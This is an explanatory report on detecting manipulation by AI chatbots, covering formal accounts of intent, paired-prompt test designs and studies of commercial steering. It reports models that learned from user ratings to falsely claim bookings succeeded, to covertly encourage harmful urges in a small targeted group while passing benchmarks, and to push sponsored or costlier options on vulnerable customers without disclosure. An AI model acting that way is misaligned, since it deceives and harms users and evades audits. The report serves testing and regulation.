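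Testers could check such predictions against existing trials. A good set of simulated users should stay longest after the hint and keep repeating that they want to leave. They should also be about as easy to mislead with a hidden goal alone as with a list of tactics. The test would have to use trials published after the model's training, because the model might otherwise repeat results from its training data. If the simulated users passed, a provider could use them to screen thousands of replies, then test only the few that seem most likely to change a decision on human volunteers.

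## Testing for purpose and incentive

An experiment can show that a reply changes people's choices, but honest reasons change choices too. Many definitions of manipulation therefore also consider what the influencer was trying to achieve. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of hidden influence requires intention, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it, even if the manipulator doesn't think of the influence as manipulation.

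Investigators can look for the purpose behind a web page in its designers' emails, but nobody drafts a chatbot's replies. Developers train a model by adjusting it so that its replies earn higher scores. Like the purchase-maximising algorithm that Noggle discusses, this process can produce manipulative tactics that nobody chose. A tester can still ask what the training rewarded and what the operator (the business that deploys the chatbot) told the chatbot to pursue.

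### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The fourth dimension is whether the influence harms them.

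One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose a company rewards a companion chatbot for long conversations. An arrow runs from the chatbot's reply to the user's decision to stay, and another from that decision to the reward. Because the path to the reward passes through the user's decision, the chatbot has an incentive to influence that decision. If the company rewarded only factual accuracy, as checked by someone other than the user, this path would disappear. The diagram has to cover all of training, though, because a model that learns by predicting text from novels is also rewarded for reproducing their manipulative characters.

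An incentive alone does not prove manipulation, since a model may never discover the behaviour that would be rewarded. Requiring intent is meant to address this, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Without that requirement, a manipulative reply could count as manipulation even if the system produced it by accident while trying out replies at random during training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly interprets the word "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban as covering systematic patterns of manipulation but not chance events.

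Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. That requirement, like the hidden-influence account, leaves out open pressure, such as a companion chatbot begging a user not to leave.

### A formal account of intent

Carroll and colleagues summarise a definition of intent by Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, which draws on criminal law. A system intends a result *r* through an action *a* if four conditions hold:

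- It could have taken a different action, *b*.
- It is able to observe whether *r* happens.
- It foresees that *a* will cause *r*.
- It benefits from *r*.

A simple way to write the third condition is P(*r* | *a*) > P(*r* | *b*), where P is the probability the system assigns. The fourth is U(*r*) > U(not *r*), where U is the value of an outcome to the system. Suppose a chatbot estimates a 45% chance that a user will renew a subscription (*r*) if it warns that cancelling will erase their shared history (*a*), and a 30% chance if it replies neutrally (*b*). If renewals raise its reward and it can observe whether they happen, then it intends the renewal when it gives the warning.

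A tester can establish the first two conditions fairly easily. The other two depend on P and U, and a language model has no list of either that a tester could read. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for its decision, and shows how to infer it from the behaviour of language models. This suggests that a tester could change what an action achieves and see whether the system still takes it. If the chatbot stops giving the warning once renewals no longer benefit anyone, renewals were probably the reason for it.

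### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether an incentive can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. They trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

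In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error from the booking system. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This tactic is harder to detect because a remark about the weather may be sensible advice.

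In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would include only about 20 with such users. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores.

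The researchers exposed the targeting by giving the trained model two descriptions of a user that differed only in the user's character. The model responded harmfully to the user described as easily led and appropriately to the one described as independent. Comparing the paired responses made this behaviour obvious, even though it was hard to see in average results.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, whose ratings they designed to be exploitable. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not measure how often commercial training does so.

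OpenAI described a milder case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too flattering. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company's standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, nobody appears to have wanted a chatbot that encouraged rash decisions, so a test that required human intent would not have identified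 this as manipulation.

### Sponsors, sales targets and retention goals

Operators can also create an incentive by writing it into a chatbot's hidden instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

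In a second experiment, users asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative and did not disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so an assessor who only checked facts would have passed every answer.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, ten of which were not in the original study. With GPT-3.5, they also varied the airline's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed the request to favour sponsors when the user could afford it, largely regardless of how much the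 company would earn. Testers should therefore compare answers with and without a sponsor, because varying the size of the commission could miss almost all of the effect.

This attention to what users could afford did not extend to loans. Maier and colleagues asked models to promote payday lenders. When a user described money troubles, the ten open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 answers, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of theirs.

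People do follow such recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which people chose e-books. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first had no significant effect. When the chatbot actively promoted them, people chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for an ordinary search page, according to a summary by Liu (2026) in *TourMart*. More than half still chose one when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products.

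Researchers have done less work on retention goals. *CogManip* (2026) describes adding instructions to steer the user, prolong the conversation or increase the user's dependence. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to emotional tactics that weaken a user's resistance. This is worrying for companion chatbots, whose operators have an interest in long conversations.

### How a paired-prompt test works

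A paired-prompt test compares a model's answers to prompts that differ in one fact only. To find out whether an operator's interest affects a chatbot's advice, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write 200 messages from users who are choosing between a free plan and a paid one. An independent person should confirm that the free plan meets each user's needs.
2. Write two versions of the operator's instructions. The first states that the company earns money from the paid plan and would like users to choose it. The second mentions both plans in a sentence of similar length but expresses no preference.
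3. Give the model every message under both versions, in a new conversation each time and with the same settings.
4. Ask assessors who don't know which version produced an answer to mark whether it recommends the paid plan.
5. Compare the two rates.

Suppose the model recommends the paid plan in 90 of 200 answers with the incentive and in 40 of 200 without it. The rates are 45% and 20%, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the answers are independent, the standard error is:

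√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 34 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The interval would be wider if the 200 messages were minor variations on ten situations, since the answers would tend to be similar.

Because the tester changed only the operator's interest, that interest must have caused the difference. If the interest never discouraged a recommendation, it caused about 50 of the 90 recommendations. The tester does not need to know the model's intent, if it has any, and the result is the same whether or not anyone at the company meant to mislead users.

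But the result does not prove manipulation. A chatbot that openly recommends its company's paid plan and explains what the plan adds is advertising, which most people accept from a shop assistant. The tester would have to read the 90 answers to see whether they hid the company's interest, invented a drawback of the free plan or pressed the user to decide quickly. The test also can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. Nor does it explain why the chatbot made the other 40 recommendations, when the free plan was enough for those users too. The model may have made mistakes, or it may have learned in training to favour paid products.

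If a language model marks the answers, its errors matter less in a paired test than in an estimate of an overall rate. Maier and colleagues had three judges label the same answers from the ten open models, and the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the judge. In a paired test, a judge that makes errors at the same rates under both versions cannot create a difference, although it can shrink one. For example, a judge that detects 90% of sponsored recommendations and wrongly flags 10% of other answers would reduce a true difference of 25 percentage points to 25 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 20 points.

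Models also change their answers in response to trivial changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. This is why the second version of the instructions needs a neutral sentence, and why a tester should add a third version that rewords it. The tester should also count how many changes go in each direction, because a sponsor's influence should push most of them the same way, while random changes should cancel out.

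Some published tests change more than one thing at once. In TourMart, Liu asked simulated travellers to judge the same holiday offers after reading either a message from a chatbot that knew about commissions or a plain list of facts. Across 143 pairs, chosen because the decision was close, the chatbot's message led to a net 11 more acceptances, or 7.7 percentage points. But a chatbot with no commission might also have made the holidays sound more attractive than a list does, so a message from the same chatbot without the commission would have been a better comparison.

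### Changing the user's vulnerability

The tester can also keep the operator's interest fixed and change one sentence about the user. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined both changes in a test of 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They first asked each model for its advice without an operator goal and kept the decisions on which it clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so the models had to argue against their usual advice.

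In one example, an airline customer had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The table shows how often the nine open models pushed the option that was the operator's goal.

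| Operator's instructions | Answers that pushed the option |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| Get the customer to choose the option | 54.1% |
| The same, described as approved company policy | 62.5% |
| The same, with points for success and a request to consider the customer's fears | 69.3% |

To find out whether models exploited vulnerable customers in particular, Jiang and colleagues paired each vulnerable statement with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then counted how often an answer used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose the operator's option. The targeting effect is:

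(rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, other customers)

For example, if the goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for the others, the effect would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the increase for the other customers removes any general rise in sales pressure and leaves the part aimed at the vulnerable customers.

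For the nine open models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money, 6.7 points for anxious customers, and absent for customers who had nobody to talk to. Customers who did not understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who did. A provider therefore can't assume that test results for one vulnerability apply to the others.

Treating customers differently is sometimes justified. A chatbot should speak more gently to an anxious customer and may have good reason to recommend a cheaper product to a poor one. Jiang and colleagues therefore did not count empathy, explanations of cost or arguments against the operator's option as exploitation. Two people who labelled 300 answers agreed very well on whether an answer pushed the operator's option (a kappa of 0.90) but less well on whether it exploited the customer (0.69).

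### What developers promise

Some of the rules developers publish for their models' behavior are specific enough to test with paired prompts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out steering users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda. The table paraphrases five rules.

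| Rule | Possible pair of prompts | Could the pair test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them | The same request with and without an operator goal that would harm the user | Yes |
| Anthropic: Claude should appeal to emotions only when this is accurate and relevant | The same facts from an anxious user and a calm one | Partly, because someone has to judge relevance |
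| Anthropic: influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign | None | No, because it concerns the model's own attitude |
| OpenAI: the assistant should not treat revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of its own | Two equivalent subscriptions, with the company names swapped | Yes, for the products tested |
| OpenAI: the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda | The same question with one suspected agenda made irrelevant | Only for agendas that a tester thinks of |

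The first rule is the most useful to a regulator because it covers what operators do, and operators have many reasons to ask their chatbots to make sales. It presumably allows a shop's chatbot to recommend the shop's own goods, so the test should use goals that clearly harm the user, such as getting them to take the $150 voucher instead of the refund.

Current models differ greatly on such tests. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of answers, whatever the instructions. With a plain sales goal, the older GPT-4.1-mini pushed it in 66.9% of answers and three Gemini models in 86.5% to 91.4%. GPT-6.1-sol's result shows that a developer can build a model that declines to work against customers, so a company whose model works against them can't say that the problem is unavoidable. The study did not include Claude, and the Claude model that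 Wu and colleagues tested came out before Anthropic published its constitution.

### Whose side a shopping agent is on

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, on systems that make purchases for consumers, raise the question of whose interests such systems serve. The proposal lets consumers decide which contracts they want to confirm and includes a duty to inform them. Dolejš explains that this duty should stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents", which take instructions from a shopper while serving a seller. The proposal's definition of purchasing systems covers any software that can make decisions with legal effect without human intervention, so it may include simple tools that follow fixed rules. It applies even if the shopper approves every purchase, and an agent that asks for approval must first state the price and the seller's identity.

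Busch had called for explicit rules on such agents in August 2025, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). Busch considers these two articles the most innovative part of the proposal. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the Act would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

A paired test suits shopping agents even better than advisers, because the tester knows in advance what the shopper wants and can check the receipt to see what the agent bought. A tester could tell an agent to buy the cheapest child car seat with a certain safety rating, then run the order three times, with a commission from one seller, with a commission from another, and with none. If the agent pays EUR 120 without a commission but EUR 180 for an equally safe seat when one seller offers a commission, the tester can compare the purchases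 without having to interpret the agent's tone.

A duty to inform may not be enough to prevent this. An agent could tell the shopper about the commission and still buy the more expensive seat, and in the e-book experiments most people chose what the chatbot promoted even with disclosure. A duty to follow the shopper's stated criteria regardless of commissions would be easier to test and would protect shoppers who never read the notice.

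### What the test misses and who can run it

A paired-prompt test detects only the influence of what the tester changes. Suppose a companion chatbot learned from novels to make people feel guilty for leaving, and does so in 30% of farewells whether or not its instructions mention retention. The two rates are the same, so the chatbot passes even though it manipulates users. The test also misses a model that flatters everyone because its training rewarded approval. To catch such behaviour, a tester has to measure how often it occurs, using a list of tactics or an experiment with users.

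The test also requires control over the operator's instructions, which outsiders rarely have. They can open two accounts, present one user as calm and the other as desperate, and compare the answers, but they can't remove a sales target they can't see. Jiang and colleagues examined how much an outsider could learn from conversations alone. Detectors they trained for this task recognised exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy, while ordinary language models used as judges averaged at most 62%. When the operator instructed the chatbot to hide its goal, the detectors could hardly tell whether the pressure came from the operator or from the model's own tendencies. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction made them considerably better at this, but probably not accurate enough to justify a fine.

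A regulator could avoid guessing by requiring the operator either to hand over its instructions or to run the test with the commercial sentences removed and let an independent assessor mark the answers. The test would be cheap because it needs only a few hundred conversations and no human participants. The assessor would have to confirm that the instructions were the ones in use, because a company could easily submit a cleaner version.

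A developer can't delete a training incentive from a finished model, so it would have to compare versions of the model from before and after training on the suspect reward, as Williams and colleagues did. OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4o in April 2025. It could have given each the same few hundred messages from users about to do something rash and counted how often each version encouraged them.
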